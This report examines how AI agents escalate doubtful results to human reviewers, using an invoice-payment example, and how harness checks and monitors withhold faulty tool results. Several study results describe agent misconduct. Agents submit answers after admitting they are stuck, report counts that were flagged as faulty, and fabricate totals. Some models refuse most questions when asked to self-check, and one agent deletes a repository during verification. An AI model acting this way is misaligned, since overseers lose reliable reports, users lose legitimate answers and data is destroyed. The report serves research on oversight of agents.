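They tested the formula on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When reviewers had time for 20% of the answers, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the minimum possible with 144 reviews and 360 errors. But the two rankings chose different errors. After all possible corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with ranking by risk (about 43 corrected) and 71.6% with ranking by review value (about 102 corrected).

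| Share of answers reviewed | Wrong answers remaining, ranked by risk | Wrong answers remaining, ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.989 | 0.903 |
| 10% | 0.962 | 0.828 |
| 20% | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| 40% | 0.704 | 0.556 |

This is weak evidence about real reviewers, because no humans took part. The researchers set the fixability of each type of error by hand and used a separate rule to determine which errors counted as corrected. When they raised the two components of fixability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. At the 20% budget, the severity-weighted share of harm left unreviewed was also higher when ranking by review value (0.668) than when ranking by risk (0.549).

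This ranking skipped every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because the correct version was hard to reconstruct. These errors are a particular concern for incomplete results, such as an invoice total that is presented as covering all 12 suppliers but leaves some invoices out. The test gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer without correcting it, but a clerk who can't find the missing invoices can still hold the payments. A company that allows this should count a result as fixable whenever the clerk can prevent the harm.

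The reason for the doubt also affects who should receive the case. Bachar and colleagues let their model mark a post as undecidable either because evidence was missing or because the policy was unclear. They suggest sending posts with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the posts where the policy was unclear to improve it. For supplier 7, the person to ask may be whoever runs the database.

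#### Whether a review would change the decision

A reviewer may also know something the agent doesn't and still not change what the company should do. Suppose a payment has a 20% risk of being wrong, which would cost $1,000, and holding it costs $50 in late fees. Releasing it has an expected cost of $200, so the system holds it. A clerk who reviews such payments finds 60% of them plausible, which lowers their risk to 8%, and the risk of the other 40% rises to 38%. The expected cost of releasing a payment is then $80 or $380, so holding it is still cheaper and the review saves nothing.

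A better-informed clerk might lower the risk to 2% in the same 60% of cases and raise it to 47% in the rest. Releasing a plausible payment would then cost $20 instead of $50, a saving of $30. Averaged over all cases, the clerk's opinion saves 0.6 × $30, or $18, which justifies a $5 review.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this quantity "boundary regret", meaning the expected loss from keeping the original decision after hearing from the human. They prove that it equals the value of consulting the human, and they check the proof in the programming language Lean. Boundary regret is zero when nothing the human might say would change the best decision.

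They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, they took the majority verdict of the other four radiologists as the truth. Before receiving a radiologist's answer, the method predicted what it might be and how much it would improve the decision. The main alternative was to review the cases in which the model's probability was closest to the decision threshold. The table shows the average gain per case when a radiologist reviewed 20% of the cases.

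| Costs | Ranked by boundary regret | Ranked by closeness to threshold | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| A miss five times as bad | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.109 |
| A false alarm five times as bad | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

When misses and false alarms were equally bad, the method beat the alternative for 22 of the 25 pairs. When misses were five times as bad, the two rankings mostly tied. In the last row, even the best ranking gained almost nothing. The model was rarely confident enough to justify a positive finding, and the radiologists' answers seldom changed that. In 97.4% of the cases where they disagreed with the model most strongly, their answers would not have changed the decision. Reviewing cases where human and model disagree can therefore waste the reviewers' time.

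Closeness to the threshold is probably the better starting point for most companies. It needs no data about the reviewers, and boundary regret did clearly better under only one of the three sets of costs. But closeness to the threshold can miss cases far from it where the clerk has decisive information, such as a supplier's own count of its invoices.

### When an incomplete result should wait

A result sent to a clerk waits in a queue and delays the results behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates the direct cost of a review from this congestion cost, which rises at least in proportion to the number of cases in the queue. If one more review delays six later runs and each delay costs $1, escalation costs $11 instead of $5, and the threshold for a $100 error rises from 5% to 11%.

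Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold for escalation depends on the length of the review queue. In their experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting case 0.03 per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. Dividing the review cost by the error cost gives a threshold of 25%. Their formula sets it at about 31% or higher even when the queue is empty, and raises it as the queue grows. A company that ignores the queue will escalate too many cases when its clerks are busiest.

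Clerks can also respond to a long queue by spending less time on each case. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this choice, assuming that the chance of missing an error falls as the reviewer spends more time. When time is scarce, it is rational to shorten reviews, but shorter reviews let more errors through. The share of errors that clerks miss therefore changes with the queue, and the company cannot measure it just once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

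Waiting can also help, because missing data may still arrive. Suppose the timeout for supplier 7 is the only reason to escalate the run, a retry in an hour has a 50% chance of working, and the delay costs $1. Escalating now costs $5. Waiting costs $1 plus a 50% chance of paying for the review anyway, or $3.50 in total. In general, waiting is cheaper when

cost of the delay < chance that the data arrives × cost of the review.

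Each failed retry should lower the estimated chance of success. When that chance falls to 20%, the two sides are equal and the company should stop waiting. Nobody makes this calculation for supplier 9, because nobody knows there is anything to wait for.

Shaikh describes the same choice for an agent that can continue working or hand over to a stronger model. A rule that compares only handing over now with finishing alone ignores the option of continuing for one more step and then deciding with better information. The best policy includes the value of this option, so continuing can be right even when handing over looks better than finishing alone. Shaikh derives the policy mathematically and tests it in simulations. A test with two real coding models used a constant threshold, so it did not test this part of the theory.

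The company also needs a rule for cases that no clerk picks up. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Whether blocking is safe depends on the costs. For the payments with a 3% risk of a $1,000 loss, blocking is cheaper than releasing them unreviewed only until the late fees on each reach $30.

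## Third view: let the agent say when it needs help

Under the cost rule, the company estimates how likely a run is to be wrong. Under the third view, the agent makes that judgment itself and asks for help when it needs it.

The agent often has more information about a gap than a score can convey. In the invoice run, it receives the timeout for supplier 7 at step 8. It could pause there and ask the clerk whether someone can send supplier 7's invoices, or whether it should pay the other 11 suppliers first. A clerk who saw only a risk score of 0.37 would know that something may be wrong, but not what. With the question, the clerk learns which invoices are missing before the agent schedules any payments. Once the clerk answers, the agent can finish the job.

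A specific question can also take less time than a review of the whole run. If an answer takes $1 of the clerk's time instead of $5, the threshold for a $100 error falls from 5% to 1%, so smaller doubts become worth asking about.

Answers to an agent's questions can make a large difference. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in the instructions for each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". They kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help. When four frontier models received all the missing information at the start, they solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

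### When models act and when they escalate

A company that relies on this view needs to know how unsure its agent must be before it escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in *Act or Escalate?* by giving eight models yes-or-no questions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Most cases came with a signal, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. One signal was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

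In the first turn of each test, the model made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second, it received the prediction back and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a human. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The table shows the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%, where the model switches from mostly escalating to mostly acting. The last column uses the cost rule to calculate the ratio of error cost to review cost that would make this switching point right.

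| Model | Switches to acting at | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A value over 100% means that the line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would still escalate most decisions. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these switching points is wrong in itself. But a wrong invoice total costs 20 times as much as a review, so the agent should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. Llama 4 Maverick at 92% and GPT-5-nano at 91% come closest to that threshold, but both start acting slightly too early.

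A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would also get far fewer escalations with the same instructions. The larger GPT model was less cautious than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model was more cautious, so size doesn't predict the direction of the change. The switching points are rough summaries, since some models escalated more at certain higher levels of accuracy than at lower ones.

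DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the signal, recorded how often the model escalated, and looked up which stated accuracy had earlier produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, this self-estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. The average self-estimate ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

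Underconfidence was also common, with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimating their accuracy in most of their tests. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its average accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. An overconfident agent implements decisions it should escalate, while an underconfident one wastes the clerk's time with unnecessary escalations. These self-estimates are indirect, however, and a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt about its accuracy.

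### Telling the agent what an error costs

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent the penalty for each outcome. The researchers told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
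|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it also reasoned before answering. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini benefited from either change, perhaps because it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. The results with more reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250. Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B made the more expensive choice in 21% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 13%.

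Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. For example, if accuracy is 91% and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The researchers tested it on four datasets, one of them not used in training, with three wordings of the costs. It made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other.

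When the researchers removed the signal, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. The made-up figure matters little when errors cost 50 times as much as a review, because any accuracy below 98% leads to escalation. When errors cost four times as much, the made-up figures are close to the accuracy at which the right choice changes, and the model was right in 48% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

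The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own accuracy. In practice, a company would have to supply the signal, for example by telling the agent how often past totals for these suppliers were correct. Measuring this requires the same audited runs as the first view. The figure would also have to reflect the problem in the current run. If 97% of past totals were correct, an agent relying on that figure would be far too confident about a run in which supplier 9's response is cut short.

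### Should "not enough data" go to a human?

An agent can also express doubt through its answer, such as a verdict of "not enough data". Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that always sends this verdict to a human, using the clinical audits on which they had tried out their framework for qualifying agents. The agents could answer yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case was medically ambiguous. An indeterminate verdict was sometimes the correct answer.

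The researchers' usual policy escalated an audit only if the agent's stated confidence was too low. The alternative escalated every indeterminate verdict and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. Across 16 systems and 31 reliability targets, the alternative sent an average of 48.9% of audits for review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviews.

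The result varied a lot between systems, and the alternative needed more review in 206 of the 496 combinations. At the 76% target, the alternative reduced the share of audits sent for review from 39.2% to 31.2% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 44.0% to 54.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the share fell from 41.6% to 28.5%, but the policy no longer qualified.

Some of these differences arise because agents state only a few confidence values, which limits the available thresholds. The researchers therefore also compared the minimum review each policy needed to reach a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the alternative needed more review for 10 of 16 systems, although it needed 2.2 percentage points less on average. At 85%, it needed more for 6 of 15 systems but 5.2 points less on average.

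The rule did well because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for yes and no. The agents' stated confidence differed much less, averaging 84% for "lack of data" and 89% for both definite verdicts, so the type of verdict added information that the confidence lacked. With a more reliable agent, the same rule could waste many reviews, and nothing in the rule would reveal this. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that a company should use both the verdict and the confidence if it can.

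The shares of each verdict imply that about two-thirds of the wrong answers were a plain yes or no, with no declared gap. A company that reviewed only the indeterminate verdicts would miss these errors.

The test also kept the assumption that clinicians are right 90% of the time, even when the record lacked the necessary evidence. A reviewer who has only that record can't supply what is missing, so escalating a gap the agent has declared makes most sense when the reviewer has another source. The clerk, for example, can phone supplier 7 and ask for its invoices.

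### Asking in the middle of a task

Agents do much worse when they have to find the gaps in their instructions themselves. Trinh and colleagues gave the same four models a tool for asking a simulated human, who supplied the missing information only when a question addressed one of the planted gaps. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent had to ask | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, agent had to ask |
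|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These figures make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models on database tasks, resolved 61% of the gaps in them. If a task has four gaps and an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it will resolve all four in 14% of attempts. But Claude Opus 4.6 still missed more than a third of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86%. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 37%. Newer models may do better.

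The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but only 36% of those questions addressed a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures. A harness could catch some of these runs by escalating any in which the agent writes that it can't do the task.

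### Training agents to ask

Asking too many questions also has a cost, so training has to reward useful questions without encouraging an agent to ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

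An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its score is 14.5%.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, to train the open model Qwen3-32B. Each question about a real gap added 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the run, the model also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found. A run with four gaps, three useful questions and two useless ones would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 points.

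Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking during programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

This reward requires a list of the gaps, which researchers have only if they planted them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question by how much the reply helps. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is

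log(probability with the reply / probability without it).

In one of the paper's examples, the question is about a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.95, the reward is 0.64 (using natural logarithms). If the probability doesn't change, the reward is zero. Because the separate model is fixed, the reward for the same exchange stays the same as the agent learns.

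*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar measure to train a second model that writes questions for the agent. In its online retail example, a tool call fails because the customer's request lacks details, and the second model asks for them. This would suit a gap like supplier 7's, where an error prompts the question, but nothing would prompt a question about supplier 9, whose query returns no error.

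### Gaps the agent does not notice

The main objection to the third view is that an agent can report only the gaps it notices, and agents often accept partial data as complete. Better judgment about when to ask for help doesn't solve this, because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap sees no reason to ask.

Even gaps in the instructions can be hard to notice. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description and the tool for asking questions, it resolved 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. It found most of the gaps only by working on the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed or contradicted parts of the instructions and let agents ask about them. In some of the failures the researchers inspected, the agent sorted an object into the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting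 rule.

When an agent doesn't ask for help, that is therefore weak evidence that its result is complete. If an agent asks for help in 10% of its runs, the other 90% include runs that went well and runs with problems it didn't notice.

A company can make some gaps easier to notice by requiring the agent to report, for each supplier, how many invoices it expected and how many it received. If the agent has no source for the expected number, it can ask for one. But it might make the number up, as the fine-tuned model did when it had no signal, so the expected number should come from a separate query that the harness can verify.

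### How protocols carry unfinished work

A tool may have information that the agent lacks about a gap in the results. For example, Supplier 9's server may have a record of all 80 invoices even though it returns only 50. The protocol connecting the tool to the agent partly determines whether the agent receives this information.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In the current version, dated July 28, 2026, a tool can respond to a call with the label "input_required" and a list of questions. The software that runs the agent then repeats the call with the answers. The database company Supabase plans to use this to get the user's confirmation before a tool creates a paid project or deletes data. The tool's code triggers the question, so the agent doesn't have to notice a problem. Supplier 9's server could use this to ask whether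 the user wants the other 30 invoices.

If the server doesn't ask for input, its response will probably be labelled "complete". In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), this label distinguishes an ordinary result from a request for input and doesn't mean that all the data is present. The MCP changelog also requires software to treat unlabelled results from older servers as "complete".

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an MCP extension for long-running jobs. A job can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, but it has no state for partly finished work. "Failed" covers only errors in the protocol itself, so a job counts as completed even if the tool returned an error. If supplier 7's server reported its timeout as a tool error, a dashboard that counted completed jobs would count that query as a success. The server can add a free-text status message but doesn't have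 to.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, has the same limitation. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* distinguishes interrupted tasks, which need input or authorisation, from tasks that have ended as completed, cancelled, rejected or failed. Google Cloud's reference for the protocol likewise lists a state for tasks that need more information but none for partial results.

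A2A also makes it harder to score the run from outside. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the protocol gives the caller no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan. If the company gave the invoice task to an accounting firm's agent, it might receive a total of $225,000 and the status "completed", with no log of the queries. Without that log, the company could not calculate the whole-run score that the first view recommends.

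Both protocols let an agent or tool include details about missing data in the result. The company and its suppliers could agree on fields for the number of records expected, the number returned and the reason for any difference. The harness would have to read these fields before releasing the total, because the status alone would not show that anything was missing.

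## Fourth view: check the result and withhold what fails the check

Under the fourth view, the harness checks what a tool returns and withholds any result that fails, regardless of the agent's judgment. This can catch a gap even if the agent doesn't notice it and the log contains no trace of it that would affect a score.

In the invoice run, one extra query could reveal the missing invoices. After the agent receives 50 invoices from supplier 9, the harness queries the same database for the supplier's total number of unpaid invoices. The count is 80, so the harness keeps supplier 9's figure out of the total. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a faulty join between two tables multiplies the rows. The output is a valid table with plausible column names, so a model checking its own work would miss the error, but a rule about the number of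 rows catches it immediately.

Such a rule is an invariant, a property that every correct result must have. A postcondition is a similar rule that must hold after a particular operation finishes. For example, after the agent schedules a payment, the payment must be in the bank's queue. Dip and colleagues built their checking system, SilentGuard, around invariants.

### The count identity

Suppose the agent asks how many of supplier 9's invoices are unpaid. A wrong number looks just like a right one, so the harness sends two more queries, one for all of supplier 9's invoices and one for those that are not unpaid. Every invoice is either unpaid or not, so the unpaid and not-unpaid counts must add up to the total.

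In general, let F be a list of conditions, C the last of them, and G the same list without C. If N is the number of records that the database reports, then

N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G).

The table shows three ways the database might respond if supplier 9 has 80 unpaid and 20 paid invoices.

| What the database does | Unpaid | Not unpaid | All | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 + 20 = 100, passes |
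| Ignores the payment filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 + 100 ≠ 100, fails |
| Never reports more than 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 + 20 ≠ 50, fails |

The harness doesn't need the true number. It repeats the test for each condition, because the database might ignore the first one instead of the last. A request with three conditions therefore needs six extra queries. In a trial without a language model, the full test caught 97.2% of faulty counts, compared with 88.0% when the harness tested only the last condition. Neither version flagged a count when the server had no fault.

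The identity can still fail for innocent reasons. If some invoices have no payment status, the database may leave them out of both groups. Someone may also add an invoice between queries, which changes the total.

### Checks on lists and requests

When the result is a list, SilentGuard checks that every record meets the conditions, that none appears twice, and that the length matches the total the API reports. Only the length check can reveal a missing record. It would catch supplier 9's gap if the response included the total of 80 results, or if a separate count query to the database returned that total.

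Other checks apply to the request. If the API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can reject a request with an unknown parameter before sending it. It can also change the value of a filter and send the query again. If the count stays the same, the API probably ignored the filter.

Dip and colleagues sent deliberately flawed queries to 15 public research APIs and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. Ten ignored a misnamed filter. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a valid filter when its value contained a typo. Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the APIs had ignored.

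### Release, warn or withhold

The count identity is an exact check, because it holds on any API that applies its filters correctly. A learned check is a pattern in past results, such as "every invoice amount is positive". It may be wrong, since a supplier might issue a credit note with a negative amount.

SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned check as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples in which the pattern held. With 30 past invoices, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. For an exact check, it is zero. The harness then acts as follows:

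- If the result passes every check, the harness releases it unchanged.
- If a check fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if it passes.
- If the second result also fails, the harness withholds the value when the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Otherwise it releases the value with a warning.

A learned check needs at least 98 clean examples to meet the 1% limit. No learned check met the limit in the researchers' tests, so they withheld results that failed an exact check and gave a warning when a result failed a learned one.

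For counts, the harness also accepts a final answer only if the number passed a check. The query behind that number must have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this second rule, the agent could verify the count of all invoices and report it as the count of unpaid ones. The harness rejects an unverified number twice, then answers that the count cannot be determined.

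Repeating only the calls that fail a check is safer than sending every call twice. In ToolMaze, a set of multi-step tool tasks, sending every call twice repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 under SilentGuard. Sending every call twice completed more tasks than SilentGuard when a fault affected only the first call (60.4% compared with 47.6%), but that gain doesn't make duplicate payments acceptable to a company.

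### Why a warning may change nothing

To test whether the harness has to act on a failed check, Dip and colleagues gave seven open models questions about how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions. The server returned six kinds of faulty response, always with a success code, and repeated the fault on every call. In some versions, an LLM judge assessed each count, with or without the results of the extra queries. The last column gives the share of correct answers when the server worked properly.

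| Method | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Judge without the extra queries, advises the agent | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Judge without the extra queries, harness blocks | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the extra queries, advises the agent | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, harness blocks | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
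| Count check, agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Count check, warning and permission to give no number | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard, harness withholds | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The judge with the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. But in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent still reported the flagged count. The agents had noticed the problem, since in a related test their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

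A risk score that only advises the agent may therefore change nothing, even when it is right. The first view avoids this problem if the harness enforces the threshold. But the judge without the extra queries left 70.8% of answers wrong even when the harness blocked everything the judge flagged, so enforcement doesn't help when the score isn't based on evidence of the fault.

Permission to give no number made a large difference on average, but not for every model. With that permission, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models, compared with 0% to 3.7% when the harness withheld the count. Among frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 11.3% of faulty runs after a warning, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna did so in 53.9% and 63.2%. SilentGuard reduced the rate to between 0% and 1.4% for all three.

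Asking the model to run the check itself is a poor substitute. When the three frontier models did this, they gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but their accuracy in runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they had begun to refuse most questions.

### When advice helps

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) argue for advising the agent. Their system learns patterns from past results and adds a warning when a new result breaks one. The warning names other tools that could supply the data, and the agent can ignore it. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of their runs without the warnings and 28.1% with them. The list of tools seems to account for the improvement, which disappeared when the researchers removed the list from the warning. Completion rose by 11.4 percentage points when they restored it.

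Dip and colleagues found that the same method left 72.2% of their counts wrong, mainly because the learned patterns flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs. Their results also suggest that advice works better when it offers an alternative. When the count check's warning named other tools, 37.2% of answers were wrong, about half as many as with the plain warning.

A harness can also offer alternatives when it blocks something. In another test, agents used nine real APIs with documentation that misnamed one filter. The harness rejected the misnamed filter and returned a list of the valid ones, which let many agents correct the query. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. A company should therefore block a result that fails an exact check and tell the agent what else it can try.

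### The Monitor and its four-stage check

Kaynar and colleagues check the final answer instead of each tool result. Their Monitor combines a four-stage test of the answer with a second, stronger model that supervises the agent after a visible error. An early version only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the test into ordinary code.

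| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none is there |
| Surface | If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result |
| Recompute | Code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received, and rejects the answer if they differ |
| Drift | A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked |

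The recalculation runs before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. After a rejection, the agent is instructed to revise and may resubmit once, so false alarms do less harm than they would under a hard block.

Across the 2,100 runs with deliberate faults, the Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift stage, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The effect varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but the share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Instructions may have worked better here than warnings did in SilentGuard's main test because every task had a second route to the answer.

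With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it acts only after an error and there was none. The code also compares the answer only with the data the agent received. In the invoice run, it would add up the same invoices as the agent, get $225,000 and accept the total.

### When there is no exact check

Dip and colleagues looked for exact checks in the documentation of 13 public APIs. They found one for 61 of 84 operations, including all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of 16 lookups by identifier. They counted none for the five operations that write data, although a harness could sometimes read a record back to confirm that it had changed. There would be fewer checks for tools with poorer documentation.

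API owners can make more checks possible by publishing rules that software can test. *SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues) examined 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, and only 15.2% had such a rule, such as a list of allowed values. The researchers also sent flawed requests to commercial APIs. The APIs returned an explicit error in all 111 cases where the parameter had a checkable rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule was written only in prose. A gateway in front of the APIs raised 110 of the 111 errors by comparing the requests with the published rules. (The researchers are affiliated with the gateway's operator.) In a test with agents, adding the allowed values for one parameter reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

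When no exact check is available, the harness can ask a model whether to release a result. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated customer service for a shop. After each run, the agent's own model read up to the last eight messages and could reject the result, but it had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). On a small set of airline tasks, it rejected the same share of failed runs but 41% of correct ones.

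Such a check can still be worthwhile. If each of the 99 rejected shop runs went to a clerk for $5, the reviews would cost $495. If the clerk made no mistakes and each error meant a loss of $100, the reviews would prevent $8,300 in losses. But the check still passed 48 failed runs as completed. It also comes after the agent has acted, so a refund or cancellation may already have taken effect.

A check before the action avoids that problem. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests fixed rules that block a booking change if it would break the airline's policy. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the agent received an explicit rejection and could try something else. In the invoice run, an equivalent rule before step 15 would block the payments until every supplier's invoice count matches.

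For programming tasks, using a separate reviewing model seems to improve accuracy more, and at a lower added cost, than making the agent recheck its own work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 designs on seven models in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026). Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish, so that it had to keep checking, raised accuracy on command-line tasks by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points and cost 60% to 76% more than the baseline. A separate reviewer that could run its own tests raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more. Checking can also cause damage. One agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, and the task failed.

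### What withholding costs

In the main SilentGuard test, withholding reduced correct answers in faulty runs from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the server ignored the word "not". The original count was often right in these runs, but the fault disrupted the queries that the harness used to check it.

The drawback looks smaller when faulty and sound runs are mixed. If a quarter of tasks have a fault, Dip and colleagues estimate that SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without a check, agents answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. In 100 tasks, withholding therefore removes about 20 wrong answers and loses about three correct ones, which is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

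A company might prefer the harness to correct a failed count. The researchers tried this by having the harness recalculate the count in another way. On the faults they designed it for, this method gave the correct count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. On 216 cases covering six new kinds of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts, including 49 failed repairs that it had marked as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts on the same cases.

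### Failures behind passing checks

All 53 of those wrong counts had passed the check. One of the new faults, for example, made the server match related words as well as exact ones. An older fault was prefix matching. Suppose 12 suppliers have 100 invoices each, and a search for supplier 1 also returns the invoices of suppliers 10, 11 and 12. The database returns counts of 400 for "supplier 1", 800 for everyone else and 1,200 in total. The first two counts add up to the total, so the count for supplier 1 passes the check even though it is four times too high.

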